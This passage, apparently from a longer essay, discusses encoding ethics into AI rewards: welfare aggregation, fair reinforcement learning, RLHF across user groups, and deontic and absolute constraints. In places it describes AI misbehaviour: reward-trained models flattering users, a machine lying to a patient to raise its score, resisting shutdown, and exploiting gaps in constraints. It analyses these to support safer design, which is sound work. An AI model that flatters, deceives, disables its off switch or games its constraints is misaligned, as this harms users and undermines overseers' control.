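One response is to use several measures, so that a bad reply has to score well on all of them. OpenAI already combined many reward signals, however, and it said that the changes in its April update, including an additional signal, together weakened the main one. In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. A veto avoids this. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems of behaviour or personality, on qualitative evidence if necessary, even when user tests look good. Milli and colleagues tried a milder method, breaking ties between tweets that a user wanted equally by favouring those less hostile to the other political side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would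 evaluate on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards a user's goals, and that would let the user overrule the machine. More measures help only if their errors differ, and thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side comparisons and return visits could all reward the same flattery.

Another response is to make the machine uncertain about its reward, so that it treats a rating as evidence of welfare, not as welfare itself. In the example with normal errors, a machine that knew the size of the errors would halve every rating. Its estimates would then be right on average, but it would choose the same reply as before. In the example with manipulative replies, the machine should treat a rating of 10 as suspect, but only if the designer has told it that such errors exist.

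The machine may also have to act under uncertainty about what welfare is. Suppose the clinic's machine gives probability p to the hedonist's totals and the rest to the totals that count undetected deception. LIE's expected total is then 14 + 6p, which beats SPLIT's 16 whenever p is above one third. At even odds LIE's expected total is 17, so the machine lies. A machine that considered only the worst case would choose SPLIT, so the designer also has to decide how cautious to make it. If the doubt is about whether Ana minds being deceived, the machine could ask her in general terms, which at even odds raises the expected total from 17 to 18. But if the doubt is about whether a lie she never discovers can make her worse off, her answer wouldn't settle it, because philosophers still disagree about that question.

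Designers can also limit how hard the machine optimises. They can stop training early, penalise departures from the original model's behaviour, or have the machine choose at random from its better options instead of taking the best. If it chose at random from the top-rated tenth of replies in the manipulation example, it would pick a manipulative one 1% of the time, however many it generated, and the average benefit would be about 4.65. This works because manipulative replies were rare to begin with. But Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models already endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, so keeping a new model close to one of these would preserve much of the flattery.

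## Combining the welfare of different people

The clinic's options have so far had one total each, but a machine has to calculate that total from separate figures for three people. Call the other two patients Ben and Carla. On the hedonist's figures, their welfare is:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| SPLIT | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| LIE | 3 | 8 | 9 |

A social welfare function combines the welfare of several people into one ranking of outcomes. Classical utilitarians add up each person's welfare. Other formulas combine the same figures differently, and some of them stop the machine from lying.

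### From the sum to the worst-off person

The sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, counts a unit of welfare equally, whoever gets it. The totals used so far, which put LIE first, are sums. The average divides the sum by n, so it ranks options the same way if the same people exist under all of them. The rankings can differ when the number of people varies between options. For example, a machine rewarded for the average welfare of a clinic's registered patients could raise its score by turning the sickest away.

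Neither formula accounts for how welfare is distributed. In an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022), the sum is higher when one user gets 10 and another gets nothing than when both get 4. Economists often require a formula to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, makes the outcome better. The sum violates this principle because such transfers leave the sum unchanged.

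Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They put each person's welfare through a function that rises more and more slowly, and then add. With square roots, KEEP scores 6.46, SPLIT 6.92 and LIE 7.56. With logarithms the scores are 4.39, 5.01 and 5.38. The machine still lies in both cases. These two formulas belong to a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, which has one parameter, α, for aversion to inequality:

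W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean. W is the level of welfare at which an equal distribution would be exactly as good as the actual one.

| α | KEEP | SPLIT | LIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.00 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4.64 | 5.32 | 6.35 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 4.33 | 5.31 | 6.00 |
| 1.9 | 3.89 | 5.30 | 5.34 |
| 2 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 5.27 |
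| infinite (minimum) | 3.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

As α rises, the choice changes from LIE to SPLIT somewhere between 1.9 and 2. At α = 1, a small benefit to someone at 3 counts three times as much as the same benefit to someone at 9, and at α = 2 it counts nine times as much. Prioritarians rarely commit to a value of α, so a designer who knows only that the worse off should have priority can't tell whether the machine should lie.

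The zero point of the scale also starts to matter, even when the same people exist under every option. Adding 1 to everyone's score doesn't change how the sum ranks the options, but at α = 2 it makes the machine switch back to lying. On the desire theorist's figures, Ana's score under LIE is −3, which has no real square root or logarithm.

The Nash product, named after John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies the scores together. The products are 81 for KEEP, 150 for SPLIT and 216 for LIE, and they rank the options in the same order as the sum of logarithms does. Multiplying Ana's scale by ten multiplies all three products by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the designer doesn't have to settle how much a unit of her welfare counts against a unit of Ben's, which is one of the worst difficulties in measuring welfare. But the method has problems at and below zero. A single person at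 zero makes the product zero however well everyone else is doing, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

The generalised Gini function sorts people from worst off to best off and gives them decreasing weights:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest score. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) halves the weight at each step from the lowest score up. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the clinic's machine lies, because lying has a weighted total of 9.25 and SPLIT has 9. If each weight is a third of the one before, the machine chooses SPLIT, which then has 7.33 to lying's 6.67.

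A person's weight in this formula depends on their rank, and therefore on how well off other people are. Suppose a fourth patient has a welfare of 7 whatever the machine does, and the weights halve as before. SPLIT now scores higher than LIE, by 9.875 to 9.625, although nothing has changed for anyone the choice affects. In the Atkinson family, an unaffected patient can never reverse a ranking. Egalitarians who think fairness depends on how people compare with one another may accept the reversal. Prioritarians, who care about how badly off each person is in absolute terms, will think it absurd.

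Maximin, which John Rawls defended on contractualist grounds, ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. It ranks SPLIT first, with a minimum of 5. KEEP and LIE tie because both have a minimum of 3, even though the other two people in LIE have 8 and 9. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so ranks LIE second. Both rules rank 5 for everyone above 4.99 for one person and 1,000 for each of the others. No single reward can express leximin, because it is a form of lexical priority, but a generalised Gini function with very steep weights comes close.

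### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show that people's welfare should be combined by adding it up. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state the theorem's premises in terms of what is good for people. The first two are that the ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person, and the ranking by how good they are overall, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of expected utility. The third is ex-ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Together, these premises imply that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when the sum of people's utilities is higher.

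The core of the proof is a comparison of two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ana and Ben a good outcome each and tails gives them both a bad one. In the second, heads gives only Ana her good outcome and tails gives only Ben his. Each of them has the same even chance either way, so by ex-ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good. Let V be overall value, set at zero when both get the bad outcome. By the expected utility axioms, the value of a toss is the average of the values of its results. So

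½V(both) + ½ × 0 = ½V(only Ana) + ½V(only Ben)

and V(both) = V(only Ana) + V(only Ben). When only Ana's outcome varies, ex-ante Pareto also makes the overall ranking agree with hers, which means that V(only Ana) is her own utility times some weight.

Further conditions are needed to ensure that the weights are positive, unique and equal. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) explains that they are certain to be positive only under a strong version of the Pareto condition. They are unique only if, for each person, there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. If Ben and Carla always did well or badly together, there would be no way to tell how much of their joint weight belonged to each. Equal weights also require assuming that welfare is comparable between people and that it doesn't matter who has which level of it.

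Even with all this in place, a prioritarian can accept the theorem if, as Sen objected, these utilities need not measure well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, then adding utilities gives the prioritarian square-root sum, which ranks 5 each above 10 for one person and nothing for the other. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk grant the objection but argue that the theorem remains significant because it links the right attitude to inequality to the right attitude to risk. A designer who uses square roots between patients must also use them within a single patient's prospects, and so prefer a certain 4 for Ana to an even chance of 10 or nothing. A designer who adds up well-being itself must be willing to accept an even chance of doubling a patient's well-being or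 reducing it to nothing.

Some prioritarians reject that tie by giving up ex-ante Pareto. Some egalitarians, following the economist Peter Diamond, give up independence. Suppose there is one dose and Ana and Ben need it equally. Giving it to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, so independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A programmer faces the same disagreement when choosing whether to average over possible outcomes before or after combining people's welfare.

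### Before or after the coin lands

Suppose a machine can either give two people welfare levels of (4, 4) for certain or toss a coin that gives them (10, 0) or (0, 10), and its designer cares about the worse-off person. The designer can average each person's welfare over the coin toss and then take the minimum, or take the minimum of each result and then average.

| Objective | Coin toss | Certain (4, 4) |
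|---|---|---|
| Minimum of expected welfare | 5 | 4 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 4 |

The machine tosses the coin in the first case and gives both people 4 in the second. With the sum, the order makes no difference, because the toss scores 10 and the certain option scores 8 either way. For any concave function, including all the inequality-averse formulas above, the function's expected value is never higher than its value at the expected welfare levels.

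Averaging first satisfies ex-ante Pareto and captures Diamond's intuition about fair chances, but violates independence. Averaging last satisfies independence but can violate ex-ante Pareto. Here, the machine rejects the toss even though both people expect 5 from it. Harsanyi's theorem implies that no inequality-averse treatment of these scores can satisfy both conditions if expected welfare is the right measure of each person's prospects.

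In the clinic, the order affects even maximin. The machine chooses SPLIT if it averages last, but if it averages first, it can do better by randomising between the other two options. Choosing LIE with probability 6/11 and KEEP otherwise gives Ana and Ben an expected 5.73 each and Carla 6.27, all above the 5 that SPLIT guarantees to Ben and Carla. Maximin seemed to protect Ana from deception, but under this policy the machine deceives her more than half the time.

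Siddique and colleagues average each person's total over runs before combining the totals across people, whereas Fan and colleagues combine first and average last, so that a policy doesn't count as fair when every run of it is unfair. Averaging first is easier to defend when the same people face the same lottery many times, as when a network shares out bandwidth every second, because their actual totals then approach their expected ones. It is harder to defend when a patient gets only one draw, because no later draw can make up for a loss.

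### Why past rewards start to matter

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Richard Bellman's principle that the best way to act from now on doesn't depend on the rewards already received. This holds when the aim is to maximize a sum of rewards, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. But past rewards can affect which option is best when the aim is to maximize the expected value of a concave function of everyone's totals.

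*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example with two people and generalised Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the better-off. One action adds rewards of (0, 10) and another adds (5, 5). On future rewards alone, these score 2 and 5, so the second action is better. But if the two people have already received (10, 0), the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the first action is better.

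The loss from ignoring the past can be severe. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n people, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives a reward of 1 to everyone except one person it chooses. If the agent remembers who received the first reward, it leaves that person out, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. An agent that sees only the present state has to guess whom to leave out. A wrong guess leaves someone with nothing, which makes the geometric mean 0, so the agent's expected score is 1/n, or 0.1 with ten people.

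The remedy is again to add memory, so that the state records each person's running total and the reward for each step is the resulting increase in W. In the two-person example, reaching (10, 0) earns 2. The first action then earns 8 and the second 5, which brings the returns to 10 and 7, the correct scores. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works in general, because the rewards add up to the final welfare minus a constant. They also argue against averaging last, claiming that only the welfare of expected returns ensures fair treatment. But their theorem uses expected welfare, the objective they reject. The two quantities are equal when nothing is random but can differ when a coin toss decides the outcome.

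Fan and colleagues avoid most of the extra states that memory brings by using an algorithm called Welfare Q-Learning. For each state and action, it stores an estimate of each person's future reward. To choose an action, it adds those estimates to the running totals and picks the action with the highest W. The estimates converge, but the resulting policy may not be the best one. For the Nash product, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy, even in a world without chance, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The proof turns dividing indivisible goods among several people, which is known to be this hard, into a reinforcement learning problem.

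Averaging first is easier. Siddique and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy without memory, although it may have to randomise. Their algorithms estimate each person's expected return, sort the people, and change the policy in the direction that most improves the weighted sum under the current ranking. Bellman's principle still fails, because the best plan can depend on where the agent starts, and an agent partway through may have reason to abandon it. In the coin toss example, a machine that recalculates after Ana wins the toss, but before anyone has been treated, would calculate that it should toss again.

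### Experiments in simulated worlds

Siddique and colleagues compared three standard algorithms, trained on the sum, with versions trained on the generalised Gini function. In one simulation the agent managed sea otters and the abalone they eat, and each species counted as a user. Every Gini-trained version kept the scarcer species at a higher density than its standard counterpart, but the combined total was lower. Training on the Gini function similarly made outcomes more equal at a simulated road junction with four approaches and in a data centre with 16 computers.

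Fan and colleagues simulated a taxi that could carry one passenger at a time on several routes. They searched for the weighted sum that gave the highest Nash product and found that any choice of weights led the taxi to neglect some route. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash score and the second-highest total. In another simulation, the agent gathered gold, gems and swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, the agent with a weighted sum gave up gems for swords. The Nash agent kept collecting about the same mixture, as expected, because rescaling the value of one item doesn't change which mixture has the highest Nash product.

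Recent results are more mixed. The policies in the 2026 paper by Siddique, Li and Cao take the weights as an input, so users can change them after training. Versions with memory and randomisation had the best Gini scores in all three test worlds. In one of them, the randomising version also had more uneven results because it collected more in total, so a better Gini score doesn't always mean a more equal outcome.

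Siddique, Li and colleagues tried to avoid retraining altogether. They left a finished policy as it was and adjusted its action probabilities as it ran, using a separate network that estimated welfare. In a world with four crops, they obtained these results with PPO, a common training algorithm:

| Version | Total reward | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
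| Adjusted while running | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on the generalised Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

Training for fairness reduced total reward by 31% but gave the worst-off crop a meaningful share. Adjusting the original policy raised the total and lowered a standard measure of inequality from 1.00 to 0.88, but left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. With two other algorithms, even training on the Gini function left that crop at or near zero. The adjustment did better in the otter and abalone world, where it produced the highest minimum populations. The 31% figure is at best a rough guide to how much fairness reduces total reward, because the crop results come from five runs and the adjusted policy could hardly have earned a higher total unless the original was well short of optimal.

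### Language models with many users

Developers of language models commonly train a reward model to predict which of two replies people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. If two groups disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with simulated users. When the two groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for the first group but fell to 42% for the second, worse than guessing.

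Their alternative groups users by their choices and learns a reward for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the language model for that group. This applies maximin to group averages, so a group can do well on average while some of its members, or some kinds of question, do badly. *MPO* (2025) relates the method to weighted sums, since taking the minimum over groups amounts to using the set of weights least favourable to the policy.

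On three datasets, the researchers measured how often each model's replies beat the original model's by each group's standards. By the minority's standards, a model trained with a single reward won 45% to 46% of the time when the reward was learned from data split ten to one in the majority's favor. The maximin model won 56% to 60% and did no worse by the majority's standards. But its group rewards were learned from data split evenly between the groups, so a single reward learned from an even split is the fairer comparison. A model trained with that reward won 52% to 54% by the minority's standards, two to eight points less than the maximin model. With only 50 test prompts, gaps of that size could easily be chance. GPT-4 also both simulated the users and judged the replies.

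Another problem with the method is that a reward model fitted to comparisons learns only the differences in reward between replies, which leaves the zero point arbitrary. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit the data equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. Unless the designer has some other basis for setting the zero points, maximin may protect a group that only appears to be doing badly.

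In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested several welfare functions with small groups of people in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each draft, and an Atkinson welfare function combined the predictions to select one draft.

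In rounds where members had disagreed about the original question, a statement selected by simple averaging won at least mild agreement from everyone 41% of the time. Participants preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time, though the members had not written their opinions to win agreement.

The team then compared statements selected by the average, the product and the minimum, and found that no formula reliably beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximise. The only clear difference was that statements selected by the average did better for the least satisfied member than statements selected by the minimum, even though the minimum is meant to protect that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already helped dissenters, so the formulas tended to favour similar statements. Prediction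 error may also have contributed, because the minimum depends on a single predicted score while an average smooths errors out. When the model drafted a statement without seeing some members' opinions, those members agreed with it less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

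## Encoding constraints on what the agent itself may do

Maximin stops the clinic's machine from deceiving Ana, but only because the lie leaves her worse off than SPLIT leaves anyone. A deontologist objects to the lie itself, whatever the welfare figures are. To encode that objection, a designer has to label LIE as a lie and then decide how much weight to give that label.

### Four ways to forbid a lie

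With total felt welfare as the reward, KEEP scores 15, SPLIT 16 and LIE 20, so the machine chooses LIE. A penalty for lying changes that choice only if it exceeds 4, and the machine then chooses SPLIT, which still breaks the promise to Ana. To get KEEP, the designer must penalise broken promises by more than 1, and the two penalties together must exceed 5.

If enough people benefit from the lie, their gains outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100, and each additional patient gains 5 if the machine lies and nothing otherwise. With 19 more patients, LIE leads SPLIT by 99 before the penalty, so the machine stays honest, but with 20 the lead is 104 and the machine lies. An absolutist can't accept this, but some deontologists do because they think high enough stakes override a duty. They rarely say how high the stakes must be.

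The obvious repair is an infinite penalty. *Bounded Morality* (2026) assigns a plan its usual discounted sum of utility if it satisfies the rules, and minus infinity otherwise. This also saves computation, because the machine can discard forbidden plans without evaluating them. But a one-in-a-million chance of minus infinity still has an expected value of minus infinity, so a plan with a tiny risk of a lie scores the same as a plan to lie all day. Emet (2010) argues similarly in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that if each killing is infinitely bad, a million killings are no worse than one. Infinite penalties also cause problems for the many learning algorithms that subtract one estimate from another, because minus infinity minus minus infinity is undefined. Programmers tend to use a very large number instead, which makes the penalty finite again.

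The other two options are lexical priority, with fewer lies ranked above welfare, and a filter that rules out lying.

| Encoding | Many more people benefit from the lie | Every option involves lying | An option carries a small risk of a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 | lies once the gain exceeds 100 | weighs the number of lies against welfare | subtracts 100 times the risk |
| Infinite penalty | never lies | treats all options as equal | treats the risk like a certain lie |
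| Lexical priority | never lies | tells as few lies as possible | avoids the risk at any cost in welfare |
| Filter | never lies | has no permitted option | depends on how much risk the filter allows |

### Whose lies count

Suppose that LIE would also prevent two lies by a colleague. The total number of lies is 2 under KEEP, 2 under SPLIT and 1 under LIE. If the reward subtracts k for every lie that anyone tells, the scores are 15 − 2k, 16 − 2k and 20 − k. LIE beats SPLIT, the next best option, by 4 + k, so a larger penalty increases its lead. Giving lexical priority to minimizing the total number of lies also selects LIE. If the reward counts only the machine's own lies, the counts are 0, 0 and 1, and any penalty above 4 stops the machine from lying.

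The prohibition most deontologists have in mind is agent-relative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives Derek Parfit's version of the distinction, in which an agent-neutral theory gives everyone the same aims and an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims. Everyone can share the aim "that there be fewer lies", but "that I not lie" is a different aim for each person who adopts it, because "I" refers to that person. If a designer replaces "I" with "the machine on ward 3", the rule requires every other machine to prevent that machine's lies, by lying if necessary.

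Emet shows why a single ranking of outcomes can't capture such a prohibition. Apply the argument to two machines, A and B, neither of which may lie even to prevent two lies by the other. For A to refrain, one lie by A must rank below two by B. For B to refrain, one lie by B must rank below two by A. But two lies by the same machine are surely worse than one. Writing "<" for "is worse than", this gives

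A once < B twice < B once < A twice < A once

which is impossible. Each machine needs its own ranking.

Designers normally write a reward for one agent at a time, so it is often easy to penalize only that agent's own lies. This becomes harder when several machines work together, because researchers often train a team on one shared reward. A penalty for lying in a shared reward is agent-neutral, meaning that it counts a lie by any member equally. If forty copies of one model staff a clinic, someone also has to decide whether a lie by one copy counts as the other copies' own. If it does, a copy may lie to prevent two lies by its duplicates.

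### Lying now to avoid lying later

Penalizing a machine for each of its own lies still lets it trade a lie now for lies later. If the reward is summed over time with a daily discount factor γ, a lie today reduces the total by k, and two lies t days from now reduce it by 2γᵗk. With γ = 0.99 and nothing else affecting the reward, the machine will lie today to avoid telling two lies up to 68 days later, but not 69. Deontologists would probably not accept that cutoff.

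According to *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter on translating moral theories into one another, deontologists typically don't let people break a promise now to reduce their own future promise-breaking. An encoding of this view must tie the prohibition to the time of action as well as to the agent. A filter does this automatically because it checks each action as it comes up. A designer could get a similar effect from a reward by giving later violations a discount factor of zero while discounting welfare as usual. But either machine could promise the same dose to Ana and Ben today, since it wouldn't break either promise until tomorrow.

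In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore thinks that it is sometimes right to violate a restriction once to avoid violating it more often oneself. In one case, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but he can help either Mark or both of the others. It seems that Joe should break his promise to Mark to keep the other two, although he shouldn't break it so that David can keep two promises. Minimizing the number of promises that Joe himself breaks gives both verdicts.

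In *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, Schuessler (2020) considers a harder case, in which someone can avoid torturing several people later only by torturing one person now. Schuessler replies that a responsible agent can always refrain both now and later, so there is no trade-off. This is partly true of machines. If a machine plans on the assumption that it will choose well later, it faces the trade-off only if all its later options involve a violation, as Joe's do. But if a machine has a known tendency to lie under pressure, its designer can't assume that it will refrain.

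The designer must also decide when a violation occurs. Portmore discusses a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and covers the bomb with the body. If the man's aim is to minimise his killings, he should shoot. Portmore argues that he has already wronged the five by planting the bomb, so the only wrong he can still avoid is using the sixth person. The same question arises for a machine that has posted five deceptive letters and could stop them by lying to the courier. The lie prevents five penalties if the penalty applies when a letter arrives, but only adds another if it applies when a letter is posted.

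### Rewriting duties as something to maximise

A penalty on the machine's own lies follows a method that the philosopher James Dreier described in 1993 for rewriting other moral theories as consequentialism. The theorist first counts "I told a lie" as part of the outcome and then, according to *Going Algorithmic*, must rank outcomes separately for each agent. Dreier and Portmore are among the philosophers who think every plausible moral theory can be rewritten this way.

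Portmore thinks the rewritten theory is also the better one. Most people would break a promise to help a friend move if doing so saved a stranger's limb or stopped a thousand other people from breaking similar promises. A theorist who treats promise-keeping as one aim among several can get these exceptions by weighing the aims, instead of having to write each one into a constraint.

A constraint with enough exceptions can be hard to distinguish from a penalty that benefits can outweigh. Portmore gives the example of a rule that permits someone to take a risk n of murdering a person only if this saves at least 1,000n lives. At a risk of one half, the act must save at least 500 lives. A machine that subtracted 1,000 points for each murder and added 1 for each life saved would follow the same rule.

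Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that the recipe works for every theory. Brown defines consequentialism generously: there must be some ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best one available. Even so, Brown argues, the theory has to be agent-neutral and can't imply that every available act is wrong. (A third condition, dominance, covers what else the definition requires.)

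Agent-relative theories fail this test because they give each person something different to maximise. This hardly matters to a programmer, who can give each machine its own reward, but dilemmas are a bigger problem. Suppose a machine has promised its only dose to both Ana and Ben, and a deontologist thinks it will act wrongly whatever it does. Any reward ranks at least one of a finite set of options highest, and on a consequentialist reading that option is right. The designer could have the machine take the option and also record that it acted wrongly, but that judgement would have to come from something other than the reward.

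Other critics accept that the rewritten theory can match the original's verdicts but think it loses the original's explanation for them. Emet argues that a worse outcome deserves more disfavour. On the rewritten theory, a murder I commit would therefore deserve far more of my disfavour than two committed by someone else, which seems self-centred. We don't think people should favour their own good deeds over other people's in this way. Emet concludes that a plausible defence of the prohibition has to refer to the victim. Portmore replies that the ranking can itself rest on the victim's status. He argues that because people deserve respect, agents should aim not to use them merely as means, and that the ranking follows from this aim.

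Schuessler gives truthfulness the same value for everyone but keeps a separate account for each agent, just as managers in a firm all handle the firm's money but answer only for their own clients. A lie subtracts v from the liar's account. A colleague's two lies don't appear on the machine's account, but failing to try permissible means of preventing them, such as a warning, subtracts a smaller amount, m. Unlike a bare count of lies, this gives a designer an objective under which the machine has a reason to warn its colleague but no reason to lie.

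*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* offers another way to keep a single scale of value. It treats "I kill" and "that person kills" as different outcomes even when they describe the same event, and ranks first-person killings lowest. Since nobody else can face the outcome "I kill" as I face it, the circle in the ranking doesn't arise. The paper concedes that this special disvalue disappears when someone views the situation from outside, as a policy-maker does. A designer evaluating a fleet of machines also views it from outside. A machine would also have to recognise its own actions, because if it read about its own lie in a log under an unfamiliar account name, it would class the lie as someone else's.

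Engineers mix the two forms. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have an agent maximise a utility for its mission, such as getting quickly from A to B, under a constraint written in deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation. But in the version of the logic they use, the agent's duty is whatever maximises a second value function. Conversely, *Going Algorithmic* describes a proposal to turn any consequentialist theory into a long list of commands, one for each situation. A trained policy that assigns an action to every state is already such a list, whatever theory its designer had in mind.

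### Absolute constraints under risk

A ban on killing doesn't specify how much risk of killing a machine may take. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, points out that if the ban covers only acts that are certain to kill, it permits very dangerous ones, and if it covers any act that might kill, it forbids even driving to the supermarket. In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a problem with a seemingly sensible compromise, which is to set a limit on risk.

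Suppose a machine may do anything with up to a 5% chance of killing someone. It may then do either of two acts that carry independent risks of 4%. The chance that at least one of them kills someone is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the machine may not do both if it evaluates them as one plan. If it evaluates each act separately, it may do both and continue, and after 17 such acts it will more likely than not have killed someone.

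The designer could cap the total risk instead. After the first act with a 4% risk, the machine would have only about 1% left, so it would refuse the second patient a treatment that it gave the first. The designer would also have to decide what the total covers. If it covered a million patients, the machine could expose each to a risk of only about one in twenty million.

Barrington proposes a form of lexical priority with rounding. The machine calculates the expected weight of the duties each act would violate, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and picks the act with the smallest result. It breaks ties by unrounded expected value. Suppose each killing weighs 1 and the unit is 0.1. A 4% risk of killing someone rounds to zero, so the machine may take it if the benefits are large enough. Two such acts together have an expected weight of 0.08, which rounds to 0.1, so the machine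 rejects the pair in favour of any plan that rounds to zero.

Rounding expectations works better than ignoring small probabilities, because the number of victims still counts. A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people has an expected weight of 1,000, which wouldn't round to zero with any sensible unit. The model also works when every option is dangerous. Risks of 31% and 32% both round to 0.3, so the machine may accept the extra percentage point to help many people. It may not accept an extra point that crosses a rounding boundary, such as from 34.5% to 35.5%. Barrington defends this restriction by arguing that a view that always let benefits justify extra risk wouldn't be absolutist.

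Rounding alone doesn't stop the machine from performing the two 4% acts one after the other. Barrington suggests making the unit smaller once the agent has taken some risk. With a unit of 0.05, the second 4% risk rounds up to 0.05 and the machine refuses. But this is another form of cap on total risk. The machine must remember past risks, and the second patient still loses out.

A stranger consequence appears in a case Barrington calls Ronnie's Revolver. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, and only one chamber is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If another chamber is next, pulling the trigger only frightens her. A 1% risk rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger to save the others. Yet if he knew which chamber was next, he should refuse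 either way, because pulling the trigger would either kill Amber or frighten her for nothing.

Barrington finds this plausible for an absolutist, but a machine built this way could have a reason to avoid learning whether its actions are dangerous. If Ronnie could check the chamber first, he would not shoot regardless of what he found, and the others would die if the loaded chamber was next. Under the model, he scores higher if he doesn't look.

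### Whether absolute constraints make a machine safe

Barrington recommends absolute constraints for safety, without assuming that absolutism is true. If an AI concludes that it should kill millions of people, either killing them is what we want or something has gone wrong with the AI. If the prior chance of the first is one in a million and that of the second is one in a hundred, the odds are 10,000 to one that something has gone wrong, so a ban is a good bet. Developers have begun to use such bans, including the hard constraints Anthropic sets for its Claude models.

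The same argument applies to shutdown. A finite penalty for disabling an off switch works only if it exceeds what the machine expects to gain by staying on, which its designers may not know. With an absolute duty not to interfere, they don't have to estimate that gain. More generally, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that if an AI has an objective defined by outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting its capabilities, since a more capable system can find more extreme strategies. It contrasts such objectives with ones that evaluate actions directly, as when an AI learns to imitate people.

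To teach a machine an absolute constraint, the trainer must punish violations even when they cause no harm. Barrington imagines a painkiller that relieves headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. The machine must be punished for prescribing it even if the patient recovers, because taking the risk is itself the violation. Another option is to train two modules, one that maximises reward and another that vetoes its proposals. The maximiser learns not to propose what the other module would veto, but it could equally learn which harmful proposals the other module fails to veto.

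The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that an AI following a standard deontological theory need not be especially safe. Barrington partly concedes the point, noting that a constraint protects people only if it covers everything its designers want to prohibit, and that a machine will have a motive to find gaps. A machine banned from killing, for example, might make people so miserable that they kill themselves. Where the machine draws the line between causing a death and allowing one is therefore a question of safety as well as moral theory.

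### Testing machines on ordered norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well existing algorithms follow norms that have a strict order of importance. The benchmark has 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent intervenes. The agent can pull a lever to divert the trolley towards three people, or push a bystander in front of it, which kills only the bystander. The higher norm forbids causing harm by pushing someone, and the lower one requires minimising deaths.

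The score is a weighted average of how well the agent follows each norm, with weights large enough to approximate lexical priority. For two norms the weights are 200 and 1, and a third norm above them would get 20,200. Pulling the lever scores 0.997 out of 1, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. This is the intended order, but the scores for five deaths and three differ by only 0.002. The priority is also not absolute, because a large enough improvement on the lower norm can outweigh a chance of less than half a percent of pushing someone.

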